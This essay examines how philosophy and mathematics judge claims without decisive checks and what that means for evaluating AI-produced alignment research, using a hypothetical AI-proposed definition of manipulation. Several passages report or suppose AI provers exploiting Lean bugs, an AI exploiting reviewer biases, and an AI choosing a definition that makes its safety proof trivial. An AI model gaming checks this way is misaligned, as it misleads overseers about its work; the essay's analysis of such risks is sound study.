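# How philosophy and pre-formal mathematics make progress without decisive checks, and what this means for conceptual alignment work done by AI

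## What a decisive check is, and which questions lack one

Scientists, mathematicians and engineers can often settle a disagreement by a procedure that everyone involved trusts, such as running an experiment, checking a proof or starting a program. Philosophers seldom have such a procedure, and mathematicians lack one when the question is whether an exact definition captures an idea that people already had. Both groups have still judged claims they could not settle this way, mostly by argument, and some of the judgments have lasted. Computer scientists still rely, for example, on the Church–Turing thesis, a claim from the 1930s that certain exact definitions capture what a person can calculate by following rules.

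How well people judge without decisive checks now matters in practice for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. AI systems now produce research, and some of the research alignment needs consists of definitions, analyses of danger and arguments for safety. People must often decide whether to rely on these before any test is possible.

### Experiments, proofs and running programs

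A decisive check is a procedure that can show a claim is wrong and whose result competent people accept. Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure. Astronomers measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919, and the measurement could have contradicted his theory.

Proofs work in a similar way. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and three have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

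The same post gives an example in which the check is whether a program runs. Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claim about the work until he saw the code compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores, and the code compiled on it.

Decisive checks can fail, but people can usually find the fault and agree that it is one. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents found flaws that year in Lean's kernel, the small program that does the checking. In response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of which has been formally proved unable to accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

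### Research that nobody can test when it matters

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" research, they check whether a measurement improves, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text. Much of the research on making AI more capable works this way.

In Carlsmith's scheme, evaluating normal science means asking looser questions: whether an experiment was well conducted, whether a hypothesis fits the rest of the data, and what it predicts next. He includes biology and physics in this category, and also mathematics, because its methods for judging proofs are strong and well established. Experts in these fields agree on a great deal, which he credits to experiment and formal methods. He points out that evaluation is harder where these are scarce, as in economics,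 where controlled experiments are often impossible.

Conceptual research has neither of these. People reach a view by thinking and arguing about a claim, and no later result shows them whether they were right. His main examples are philosophy, forecasting the long-run future and some political debate.

Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how it can be evaluated, whatever skill it takes. Relativity was a giant conceptual breakthrough, Carlsmith writes, but it does not count as conceptual research because it could be evaluated with predictions and formal methods. The same criterion answers the objection that ordinary science is full of conceptual thinking. A biologist who suspects that an experiment does not measure what its designers believed is thinking conceptually, but the work is still normal science because further measurements can test the suspicion.

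Whether a question has a decisive check can change over time. A forecast about 2040 has a true answer, but nobody can look it up in 2026. Researchers could once only argue about whether an AI might behave well in training only in order to deceive its trainers, but they can now test parts of that question.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They call a question conceptual when people have no realistic access to the true answer and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but can still make progress by debating arguments. Their conceptual questions include whether a given formalization faithfully represents an intuitive concept. Their non-conceptual questions include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It was still unproved when they wrote, but an open problem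 is not conceptual if everybody knows what would settle it.

### What a proof checker certifies

An informal notion is a concept that people use competently without an exact definition. A formalization is an exact mathematical definition offered to replace it. Formalizing a notion can go wrong even when the notion is already nearly exact.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is stated for the "natural numbers", which include zero in Lean. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean still compiles it, because it is a well-formed statement, though not of Fermat's theorem. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

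A misstated problem does limited harm if the statement is false, since no proof of it will pass. A misstatement that makes the problem too easy is worse. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers, about 10,000 problems counting the different versions. In 398 cases, the paper's software could mechanically demonstrate a fault, such as a statement that was unprovable or vacuous, meaning that its conditions were impossible to meet. One problem concerned the shortest period of a repeating sequence. The formal version required that no smaller number be a period, but it did not exclude zero, which is trivially a period of any sequence. Nothing could meet that condition, so a prover could derive any conclusion from it.

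Careful people make these mistakes. *Formal Conjectures*, a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 formal statements, requires review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, but its maintainers have still had to fix 291 statements that did not match the intended meaning of their sources (*Formal Conjectures*, 2026). Sometimes the source was at fault, as when several attempts to formalize one of Paul Erdős's problems showed that the informal version needed extra conditions, and the published wording changed.

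In all these cases the mathematicians knew, or soon worked out, what they meant. For example, once someone points out that a statement of Fermat's theorem allows zero, nobody defends that version.

### A statement that everyone agreed on

On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines of Lean long, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The communities applied four criteria. The top one was that the statement itself is correct. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. The other three were that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers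 accept the proof.

The hypothesis is that every input at which the zeta function equals zero has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at the negative even numbers. The Mathlib wording, which Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* reproduces, adds the condition that the input is not 1. Zeta has no finite value there, but Lean needs a value for every input, so the library assigns an arbitrary one. The condition keeps that choice from affecting whether the hypothesis is true. Experts vetting the statement have to catch details like this, and they had plenty of time. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis well over a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have changed the wording to suit the proof.

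Mathematicians accepted the result before they understood it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed when he ran the checks himself. He also links to a human-readable account he was still writing, a 265-page draft that relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, falls between this case and a truly disputed definition. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in October 2026. About 5,600 lines of definitions fix the meaning of the theorem's statement, and according to the Xena post, its author had met no one who claimed to have checked all of the crucial ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. That makes sense for a theorem of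 this kind, because a wrongly defined entry would probably leave a real group off the list. The claim that the list is complete would then be false, and no proof of it would exist.

### An AI that defines manipulation

Conceptual alignment research is work on making AI systems safe that neither experiments nor formal methods can evaluate when someone has to judge it. Carlsmith, who hopes to use testable AI research to build trust in the untestable kind, includes the following:

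- threat models, which describe how an AI system could come to do serious harm;
- formal accounts of notions such as agency, or of reasoning under uncertainty about mathematical facts;
- proposals for aligning AI systems that nobody can test yet, and criticism of them;
- overall strategies and safety cases, which are arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use.

Suppose an AI system doing alignment research proposes a formal definition of "manipulation". It then proves in Lean that a certain training method yields systems that never manipulate anyone in that sense, and every kernel accepts the proof. A company now has to decide whether it may tell its users that systems trained this way will not manipulate them.

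This case resembles existing work. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) cites research that uses causal models, which represent mathematically what influences what, to define when an AI system is honest, deceptive or manipulative.

Proof checking can verify the derivation, and experiments can partly test whether a real training run meets the theorem's assumptions. But the company has no definition of manipulation as settled as the wording of the Riemann hypothesis. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) observes that what counts as manipulation varies by field and remains contested. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses the term for influence that deliberately circumvents or depreciates a person's capacity to reason. But *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a philosophy paper, argues that counterexamples have severely undermined accounts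 based on bypassing rationality, and that the most influential rival, which treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, also fails.

Suppose the AI's definition counts an influence as manipulation only if it works by planting a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics for getting someone to do what you want that one could reasonably call manipulation. They include nagging the person continually and threatening to sulk or withdraw your friendship if they refuse. Neither needs a false belief, since the threat can be sincere. A system could therefore do both to every user and the theorem would still hold.

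The existence of the proof also doesn't support the definition, though it did for the finite simple groups. The theorem is that something never happens, so every case the definition leaves out makes the theorem easier to prove, and a definition that nothing could satisfy would make it trivial. The AI also chose the definition and the theorem together, whereas Alpöge had to prove a statement that other people had already written down.

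An experiment would not obviously rescue the company. To count how often a system manipulates people, the experimenters must first decide what to count.

### Acceptance and truth

Suppose the company shows the definition to a panel of philosophers and psychologists, and they approve it. Their approval does not make the definition right. Communities have accepted false claims and rejected true ones, and with a conceptual claim there may be no later event that exposes the mistake. We can still ask how much evidence the panel's approval provides.

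The measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a procedure is to accept a true claim than a false one. If the panel accepts 90% of the true claims that reach it and 30% of the false ones, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 3. Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance had odds of 1 to 1, and after approval the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. Someone who gave it 20% had odds of 1 to 4, and now has 3 to 4, or about 43%.

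Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 claims, 20 are true, and the panel accepts 18 of those, along with 24 of the 80 false ones. Only 18 of the 42 accepted claims are true, so a sceptic who respects the panel should still think this definition is more likely wrong than right.

A panel that approved 90% of everything would have a ratio of 1, and its approval would be no evidence that a claim is true. Most of the gain comes from rejecting false claims. If the panel approved 3% of false claims instead of 30%, the ratio would be 30, and its approval would raise the sceptic's 20% to about 88%.

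How often false claims get through also depends on who proposes them. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. Some evidence supports this classification. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a faulty proof appear to succeed, and at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover, depended on it. They expect AI provers trained with rewards to find any loophole that raises the reward.

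Lean's developers could see that bug and fix it. A panel judging definitions of manipulation may have loopholes too, such as a bias toward fluent writing, and an AI system that learned from human approval might exploit them without anyone noticing. A figure of 30% measured on the work of human philosophers could then be far too low for the AI's work. Such a figure is hard to measure because that takes a supply of claims already known to be false. The best available substitutes are claims that people first judged by argument and later settled by other means.

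## Whether philosophers converge, and what follows if they do not

Philosophers have judged claims by argument for more than two thousand years, so their record should contain evidence about how well argument works. Nobody can count how often they were right, because the right answers to most philosophical questions are unknown. It is easier to find out whether they come to agree. Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophers have reached much less agreement on the questions they care about most than scientists have on theirs.

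### Chalmers's thesis

David Chalmers, a philosopher known mainly for his work on consciousness, thinks that philosophy obviously makes some progress. His thesis is that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on its big questions. He defines the terms as follows:

- The big questions of a field at a given date are the ones its members would have listed as big at that date. For philosophy his examples include how mind and body are related, how we know about the external world, whether there is a god and whether we have free will.
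- Collective convergence on an answer is the increase in agreement on it between the start and the end of a period.
- Convergence is large if it matches what mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists achieved on their own big questions in the same period.

The questions have to be ones that were big at the start. People tend to call a question big partly because they disagree about it, so any field would do badly if we measured agreement on its current list. Chalmers leaves open how to measure agreement, but he suggests a variant of Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic equal to 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between pairs of respondents and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Full agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

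His argument has two premises:

1. Philosophers have shown no large collective convergence on their big questions.
2. If they have shown none, then they have shown no large collective convergence to the truth on those questions either.
3. So philosophers have shown no large collective convergence to the truth on their big questions.

The second premise could be false, even though it looks like a truth of logic, because "large" means "as large as in the hard sciences". If scientists had converged strongly on falsehoods and philosophers weakly on truths, philosophers would have converged less than scientists overall, but at least as much to the truth. Chalmers thinks this unlikely. He considers the worry that most scientific theories eventually turn out to be false, and replies that we can pose each question as a choice between a few broad options, so physicists can get the details of a theory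 wrong and still pick the right option.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that philosophers have not converged. Chalmers compares two lists from the early twentieth century. By 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved around ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set out in 1900, and partly solved seven. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, also on Hilbert's list, in 2026. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), and have come close on almost none. The comparison favours mathematics in one respect, since Hilbert mostly chose questions that a proof could settle, but that is also the difference Chalmers is pointing to.

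### What philosophers told the PhilPapers surveys

Chalmers gets a broader picture from a survey that he and David Bourget ran in 2009 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. They sent thirty questions to about 2,000 members of 99 leading philosophy departments in North America, Europe and Australasia, most of them in the English-speaking "analytic" tradition. About 47% replied. Respondents could accept a view, lean toward it, or give another answer, such as that the question was too unclear. The table combines "accept" with "lean toward" for seven of the questions.

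| Question | Most popular view | Main rivals | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| External world | It exists and we can know about it, 82% | Skepticism 5%, idealism 4% | 9% |
| God | Atheism 73% | Theism 15% | 13% |
| Free will | Compatible with determinism, 59% | We have it, but it is not compatible with determinism, 14%; we have none, 12% | 15% |
| Mind | Physicalism (the mind is physical) 57% | Non-physicalism 27% | 16% |
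| Status of morality | Moral realism (there are objective moral facts) 56% | Anti-realism 28% | 16% |
| What makes acts right | Deontology (duties and rules) 26% | Consequentialism 24%, virtue ethics 18% | 32% |
| Personal identity | Psychological continuity 34% | Biological continuity 17%, some further fact 12% | 37% |

Realism about the external world had 82% support and was the only view above 80%. Three others had over 70% and another three over 60%. On the remaining 23 questions, no view reached 60%. Even the agreement on realism is less impressive than it looks because, as Chalmers notes, the harder question is how we know about the external world.

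Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 with a wider group of about 7,700 philosophers, of whom about 23% took part. The questions that had drawn the most agreement in 2009 got similar results. *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* (Smith 2024) reports that 79% favoured realism about the external world. It also reports that 72% thought there is a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not depend on experience), compared with 71% in 2009, and that 62% accepted a distinction between sentences true by meaning alone and sentences true because of the world, compared with 65%. The two surveys covered different groups of people, so small differences between them don't show that anyone changed their mind.

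Comparing the same people's answers in both years is more informative. *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, by Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, reports that the largest gain for any view that already led its question was 2.1 percentage points, when support for the psychological view of personal identity rose from 35.6% to 37.7%. At that pace, the view would still have less than 60% support after another century. Eleven years is a short period, though, and people rarely abandon a position in mid-career. Chalmers says that a proper test of his thesis would need surveys from 1909 and 1809, which do not exist.

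The 2020 survey also asked about progress, and 46.6% of respondents said that philosophers make a little, while 41.7% said that they make a lot (Keren, *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy*). Chalmers had expected his modest pessimism to ring true to almost anyone deeply involved in philosophy.

### Why an argument seldom settles anything

Chalmers's main explanation is that philosophical arguments depend on premises that an opponent can reject without giving up much. Mathematicians reach strong and surprising conclusions from axioms, and scientists do so from observations. He calls a premise a consensus premise if a community treats denying it as out of the question, or at least as giving up an enormous amount. Philosophers can use consensus premises too, including any theorem or experimental result. But to reach a conclusion about, say, free will, they need a further premise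 linking it to those results, which somebody can usually deny.

Chalmers's own best-known argument is a good example. A zombie, in the philosophical sense, is a being that is physically identical to a person but has no conscious experience at all. The argument runs:

1. Zombies are conceivable, meaning that we can describe one fully without contradicting ourselves.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible, meaning that there could have been such beings, even if the laws of nature rule them out in our world.
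3. If zombies are possible, then consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, and physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

In the 2009 survey, 16% of respondents said that zombies are inconceivable, which rejects the argument's first premise, and 36% said that they are conceivable but not possible, which rejects the second. Another 23% said that they are possible, and 25% gave some other answer. Neither premise was rejected by a majority, yet 57% of the same respondents accepted physicalism. The argument's opponents disagree about which premise is false.

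Those who deny the second premise often compare consciousness with water. Someone ignorant of chemistry can conceive of water that is not H₂O, but if water is H₂O, there could not have been water without H₂O. They say a conscious experience might likewise just be a brain process, however easy it is to imagine one without the other. But they then have to explain why the link between experiences and brain processes still seems puzzling to people who know the science, when the link between water and H₂O does not. Many answer that our concepts of our own experiences work in an unusual way, which is an extra commitment, but one a physicalist can accept.

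Chalmers describes this as the normal outcome. An argument eliminates the crude version of a view, the view's defenders learn what else they must believe, and a more sophisticated version survives. Philosophers on both sides often reason backwards, starting from their certainty that the conclusion is false and denying whichever premise is easiest to give up. Chalmers calls the result "sophisticated disagreement".

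Scientists can protect a theory in the same way, by changing the background assumptions that connect it to the evidence, but they share standards for when this has gone too far. Smith's example is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released. Its defenders kept revising the theory to fit new combustion experiments, many of them by Antoine Lavoisier in the 1770s, but by the early 1800s the revisions had become too strained and chemists had abandoned the theory. Philosophers find it much harder to convince each other that a rival view has reached that point.

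A dispute about the AI's definition of manipulation could easily remain unresolved, like the dispute over the zombie argument. A critic might argue that nagging someone until they give in is manipulation, so a definition that excludes it is wrong. The company, or the AI, could reply that nagging is pressure, not manipulation. Most people might find the reply unconvincing, but it is not absurd, and no proof or experiment will refute it.

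An argument that fails to persuade everyone may still be a good one. Chalmers points out that a premise can be true, and some people may know it to be true, even if others can deny it. An argument can also move someone who had no view without moving committed opponents. Peter van Inwagen, whose pessimism about philosophical agreement inspired the thesis, counts an argument as successful if it would convince ideal reasoners who start out undecided, even with an ideal opponent arguing against it. He suggests that no philosophical argument for a substantive thesis meets this standard. Chalmers thinks the survey results cannot establish that, because real philosophers are too far from ideal.

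### Why the premises stay open to denial

If arguments fail to compel agreement because people can deny their premises, we still need to explain why philosophers have so few premises that everyone must accept. Chalmers considers seven explanations and thinks each may be partly right.

The most popular explanation among philosophers for their limited convergence is that questions leave the field once people have developed good methods for answering them. Physics, psychology, linguistics and economics all came out of philosophy this way, so the questions that remain are those that still lack a method. Chalmers grants much of this but points out that psychologists have not settled how mind and body are related, and linguists have not settled the deepest questions about meaning. The explanation also does not account for why these particular questions remained.

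A more radical explanation is that there is no truth to converge on. Chalmers has some sympathy with this for ethics, but moral philosophers also disagree about whether there are moral truths, and that question presumably has an answer. Another explanation is that philosophers may be talking past each other, using "free will" or "knowledge" in different senses and each being correct in their own sense. Chalmers thinks this happens often, but that a real dispute usually remains after people clarify their terms.

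The explanation closest to the one about premises is that philosophical theses are far from anything we can observe. But claims about the very small and the distant past are also far from observation, and physicists and biologists do agree on those. Mathematics is further still from observation, and there axioms take the place of data. Philosophers have nothing comparable, and Chalmers thinks that pointing this out restates the problem instead of solving it.

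The remaining three explanations concern the people involved. Professional rewards and loyalties affect what philosophers believe. Chalmers mentions W. V. Quine, whose attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact became widely accepted while he held a powerful position and trained many graduate students. Human minds may also be badly suited to philosophical questions, and evolution may explain why, since our ancestors gained nothing from being good at them. But scientists have loyalties too, and our ancestors had no more need for abstract mathematics. Each explanation therefore also requires an account of why philosophical questions are more vulnerable to these weaknesses, which Chalmers leaves open.

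Grundmann, in *Progress and Historical Reflection in Philosophy*, proposes that the main reason philosophers do not converge is the variety of methods they use. This fits Smith's point that philosophers often disagree about what would count as evidence for an answer, including whether intuitions about imaginary cases do. If so, the two sides may disagree about what would support a premise even before either side denies one.

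Van Inwagen and Colin McGinn conclude, more bleakly, that humans are not intelligent enough to answer the big questions. Chalmers thinks the matter is undecided, but says that if they are right, we might build artificial minds more intelligent than ourselves, which could build still more intelligent ones and finally answer these questions. Even then, we would not automatically have premises we could not deny. If an AI reached the truth about manipulation by reasoning that no human could follow, the company would be no better at recognizing the right definition.

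### Whether there is more agreement than the surveys show

Daniel Stoljar argues in *Philosophical Progress* (2017) that the surveys miss the problems philosophers have already solved. When they solve one, a new problem often takes over its name, so the same debate seems never to end. In his view, there have been several mind–body problems, and philosophers agree on how to solve at least some of them. Keren quotes his claim that there has been "considerable convergence on how to answer the earlier big questions".

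This is a serious objection, because Chalmers's own definition requires him to look at the earlier questions. Some cases support Stoljar. According to Ross's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), idealists, who hold that reality is in some way mental, dominated many philosophical debates well into the 1950s. By 2009, only 4% of the philosophers surveyed accepted idealism about the external world. The idea that a non-physical mind moves the body has also lost much of its appeal, because physicists have good evidence that physical events have sufficient physical causes.

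Both examples have limits as evidence that argument works. Physicists supplied the evidence against a mind that pushes matter, and Chalmers says that many philosophers have resisted its pressure anyway. Philosophers did retreat from idealism, but agreeing that it is false rules out only one answer, and a survey would look the same whether a good argument or a change of fashion had caused the retreat. Chalmers accepts that some old questions have dropped off the list because people came to agree on them, including whether all human beings are equal, where philosophers moved along with everyone else. He maintains that such questions make up a smaller share in philosophy than in the hard sciences. Nobody has the historical surveys that would prove him right, but Russell's list counts in his favour.

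Bryan Frances and Herman Cappelen, both writing in 2017 and summarized by Dellsén and colleagues, object that philosophers agree more than the PhilPapers results suggest. Frances stresses that philosophers widely agree on some questions while widely disagreeing on others, and both suspect that the survey was unrepresentative. The objection has some merit, since the survey's designers chose well-known questions on which philosophers hold rival views, and such questions leave out what every philosopher takes for granted. As an example of agreement, Grace Helton says it would be hard to find an academic philosopher who thinks we ought to abolish large-scale technology, although the position is coherent and has something to be said for it.

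But the agreement Frances has in mind is mostly compatible with Chalmers's thesis. Chalmers says that philosophers have converged on many smaller claims, and on conditional claims that anyone who accepts one view must accept another, but he denies that they have converged on the big questions. Cappelen adds that economists agree no more about their big questions than philosophers do. That may well be right, but Chalmers leaves the social sciences out of his benchmark. If anything, economics supports his explanation. Economists can seldom run controlled experiments, as Carlsmith also observed, so they have fewer results that an opponent must accept.

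### Agreement that an answer is wrong

Van Inwagen says that if most philosophers agree on any thesis, it is a negative one. The standard example is that knowledge is not just justified true belief. Many philosophers had assumed that it was. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified true belief but seems not to know. If you look at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, you may believe, truly and with good reason, that it is noon, but you were right by luck, and most people would hesitate to say that you knew. Philosophers widely accept that Gettier refuted the old definition, but they still disagree about what should replace it.

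Chalmers informally asked philosophers over the internet for arguments that nearly everyone in the field regards as having established their conclusions. Most of the suggestions were refutations. They included the objection that simple versions of utilitarianism would permit taking a person's organs by force to save several others, and Gödel's theorem, which undermined the view that mathematics is just the manipulation of symbols by rules. David Lewis's formal proof that the probability of a conditional cannot in general equal a conditional probability is a similar case.

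These arguments succeed partly because a single counterexample can refute a general claim. The critic needs only one judgment that nearly everybody shares, such as that the person with the stopped clock does not know the time. To establish the claim, its defender needs premises that cover every case, and an opponent can object to any of them.

A panel of philosophers advising the company on the AI's definition of manipulation is more likely to agree that the definition is wrong than that it is right. When the panel does agree to reject it, members can usually point to a reason, such as a counterexample. The person who sulks until others give in may be such a case. If almost everyone on the panel, including those who like the definition, agreed that the sulker is manipulating people, the definition would be hard to defend. If the panel found no such case, the company would learn less, only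 that the definition had survived some determined attempts to refute it. The AI could also repair the definition to cover sulking, and the panel would then have to look for counterexamples again.

### From disagreement to lack of progress

Chalmers's thesis concerns convergence, and he counts convergence to the truth as one form of progress among several. Many writers go further and infer from the disagreement that philosophers make little progress. Dellsén and colleagues analyze this inference and find two arguments for it, each of which links disagreement to progress through an intermediate step.

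One argument is that if experts are widely divided on a question, none of them is justified in believing an answer, and without justified beliefs they have made no progress. Conciliationism, the view that you should lose confidence when someone as capable and well informed as you disagrees, supports the claim about justification. Chalmers resists that claim in some cases, since he thinks that no number of dissenting colleagues would undermine his knowledge that he is conscious. But Thomas Kelly, who is sceptical of the general argument, concedes that standard conciliatory views imply agnosticism where expert opinion divides more or less evenly.

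Dellsén and colleagues therefore dispute the other half, the claim that progress requires justification. They imagine a field in which one theory after another has failed until its current researchers reach the right answer. Given that record, the researchers may not be justified in trusting their theory, but getting something right after generations of failure is surely progress. On this view, progress consists in finding the truth, and justification is valuable because it helps people do that.

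The other argument is that a field whose experts disagree has no collective answer, and so has made no progress. Dellsén and colleagues reply that any threshold of agreement for having an answer is arbitrary. If the threshold were 80% of experts accepting an answer, for example, it would be strange to count a rise from 75% to 85% as progress but not a rise from 65% to 75%.

They then describe other accounts of progress. On one, a field makes progress when its experts' answers get closer to the truth on average. Suppose a hundred experts all accept an answer that scores 0.4 on some scale of closeness to the truth, and fifty of them switch to one that scores 0.6. The average rises from 0.4 to 0.5, so the field has progressed, even though it has gone from complete agreement to an even split. On another account, a field makes progress when its publications put people in a better position to understand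 the subject, whatever the experts believe. A clear defence of the true moral theory would then be progress even if it convinced nobody in the profession.

I find little to fault in this account of what progress is, but it doesn't help anyone who has to act on the result. The scores of 0.4 and 0.6 were invented for the example, and nobody can work out such scores for a real debate. Dellsén and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement makes it harder to tell which changes are improvements. They regard this as less worrying than a lack of progress, which is true for philosophy's reputation, but it is nearly as bad for a company choosing between definitions of manipulation. The right definition may already be published alongside several wrong ones that have equally capable defenders.

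Keren argues that the pessimists have mistaken the goal. If philosophy has a primary goal, it is to understand philosophical problems, and disagreement about the answers does not show that people understand the problems poorly. He reports that a majority of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 accepted or leaned toward the view that understanding is the goal. Chalmers agrees that understanding has increased but calls settling for it a "lowering of our sights". The company would also gain from understanding, since it would learn which kinds of influence each definition overlooks, but it would still have to pick a definition.

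### Two imaginary communities

Unlike the writers discussed so far, Helton (2022) doubts that agreement among philosophers would be welcome. In *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, she asks us to imagine two communities of philosophers, each as large and long-lived as we like. Members of the convergent community broadly agree on the central questions and argue only about details. For example, nearly all of them think free will is compatible with determinism, but they disagree about why. In the divergent community, people defend every position they can think of, including that they themselves do not exist, and no majority lasts for long.

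Helton has the intuition that something must have gone wrong in the convergent community, while the divergent one might be flourishing. She considers two ways to explain the intuition away. One is that we prefer what we are used to, but many philosophers are embarrassed by the disagreement they are used to. The other is that we assume somebody is enforcing orthodoxy, but the intuition remains when she stipulates that everyone thinks freely. For readers who don't share the intuition, she starts instead from how hard it is to imagine millions of philosophers over several centuries reaching stable agreement by good reasons, using anything like current methods. Improving those methods doesn't seem to help. For instance, when philosophers began to examine the aims of their debate about truth, some concluded that there are several correct theories of truth, which added another position to the dispute.

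She concludes that either widespread agreement on the central questions is a sign of a defect, at least in some areas of philosophy, or current philosophical methods are hopelessly inadequate and we live in something like a pre-scientific age.

The intuition is probably weaker evidence than Helton suggests. Hardly anyone is disturbed that mathematicians have agreed for over two thousand years that there are infinitely many primes, because anyone can follow the proof. Agreement among philosophers may disturb us because arguments rarely compel it, so we suspect that something else produced it. We can test that suspicion in a particular case by looking at how people came to agree. Helton also allows that a small school of thought can agree without any defect, so she gives no reason to distrust a panel of ten merely because it is unanimous, though the company should still ask how it chose the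 ten.

### What agreement would be worth

Smith asks whether we would have reason to believe a philosophical claim if most philosophers came to accept it. According to a result from voting theory, majority opinion is a good guide to the truth when, roughly, people judge independently and are on average more likely than not to be right. She thinks philosophers may well be independent enough, since their profession rewards them for saying something new, but she doubts whether they are right often enough.

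The doubt rests on myside bias, the tendency to seek, produce and judge evidence in ways that favour one's existing beliefs. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it does not. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing. Later research suggests that intelligence does not protect against this bias, and that clever people may even be better at defending what they already think.

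A philosopher with a strong opinion will therefore tend to finish an inquiry with the same opinion and better arguments for it. Whether they end up right depends largely on whether they started out right, and for most questions we have no reason to think the majority did. Smith concludes that agreement among philosophers gives us no reason, even a provisional one, to think the accepted view is true. Scientists have the same bias, but they agree on more standards of evidence, and experiments regularly contradict their views.

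She considers whether some questions escape this problem. People seldom arrive at university with strong feelings about the rules of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, but many do about God or the role of government. Agreement on abstract or narrow questions might therefore count for more. But students also acquire loyalties early, and she cites G. A. Cohen's observation that most philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most who trained at Harvard did not.

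Smith's conclusion is stronger than her argument supports. She shows that we cannot assume philosophers are right more often than not. In the previous section's terms, this leaves the likelihood ratio of their approval unknown, which is different from showing that it equals 1. We can also look for agreement that myside bias doesn't explain. The bias explains why people who already leaned toward a view end up agreeing with it, but not why people who began on opposite sides end up on the same one. Someone who gives up a position they have publicly defended is moving against the bias. Smith mentions three such cases: Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected the theory of propositions from his own *Tractatus*, Laurence BonJour abandoned the coherence theory of justification after repeatedly defending it in print, and Frank Jackson came to reject his own famous argument against physicalism. She raises these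 cases as a possible objection and replies that they are rare, which is true but is also a reason to take them seriously when they happen.

The company could use this when it picks its panel. Approval from philosophers who already think manipulation is a kind of trickery would be weak evidence for a definition based on false beliefs. It would be much better evidence if panelists who had published against trickery accounts came to accept the definition. Most people have convictions about concrete, practical matters such as what counts as manipulation, so Smith's worry applies more here than to most topics in logic.

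### Relying on other people's results

Lewis Ross's 2026 paper, published by the Aristotelian Society, starts from the observation that philosophers, like scientists, divide big questions into small ones and write thousands of specialized papers on them. This makes sense if they can build on each other's results. But many philosophers think it wrong to accept a philosophical claim on someone else's word, which suggests that much of this effort is wasted.

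Ross agrees that nobody should settle a big question by asking a colleague. A different colleague would probably have given a different answer, so the choice would be arbitrary. But he argues that relying on colleagues can be reasonable within a research programme, a group of people who share enough assumptions and methods to work on the same project. A social choice theorist, who studies how groups can combine their members' preferences, can reasonably trust another who reports having proved a result from axioms they both accept. Someone who thinks only welfare matters morally can rely on a like-minded colleague's analysis of a healthcare policy. A philosopher working alone would build on earlier conclusions without rechecking the foundations every time, and Ross sees no reason why a group should not do the same.

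Ross therefore argues that progress happens within research programmes. In the sciences, researchers can rely on each other's published results, but moral philosophers are not generally disposed to accept what other moral philosophers publish. Even so, the members of a single programme might already have the right answer to a big question, and know that they do, while members of other programmes disagree. One objection is that they must refute their rivals before they can know this. Ross replies that we all know many things without being able to refute the sceptic who doubts that the external world exists.

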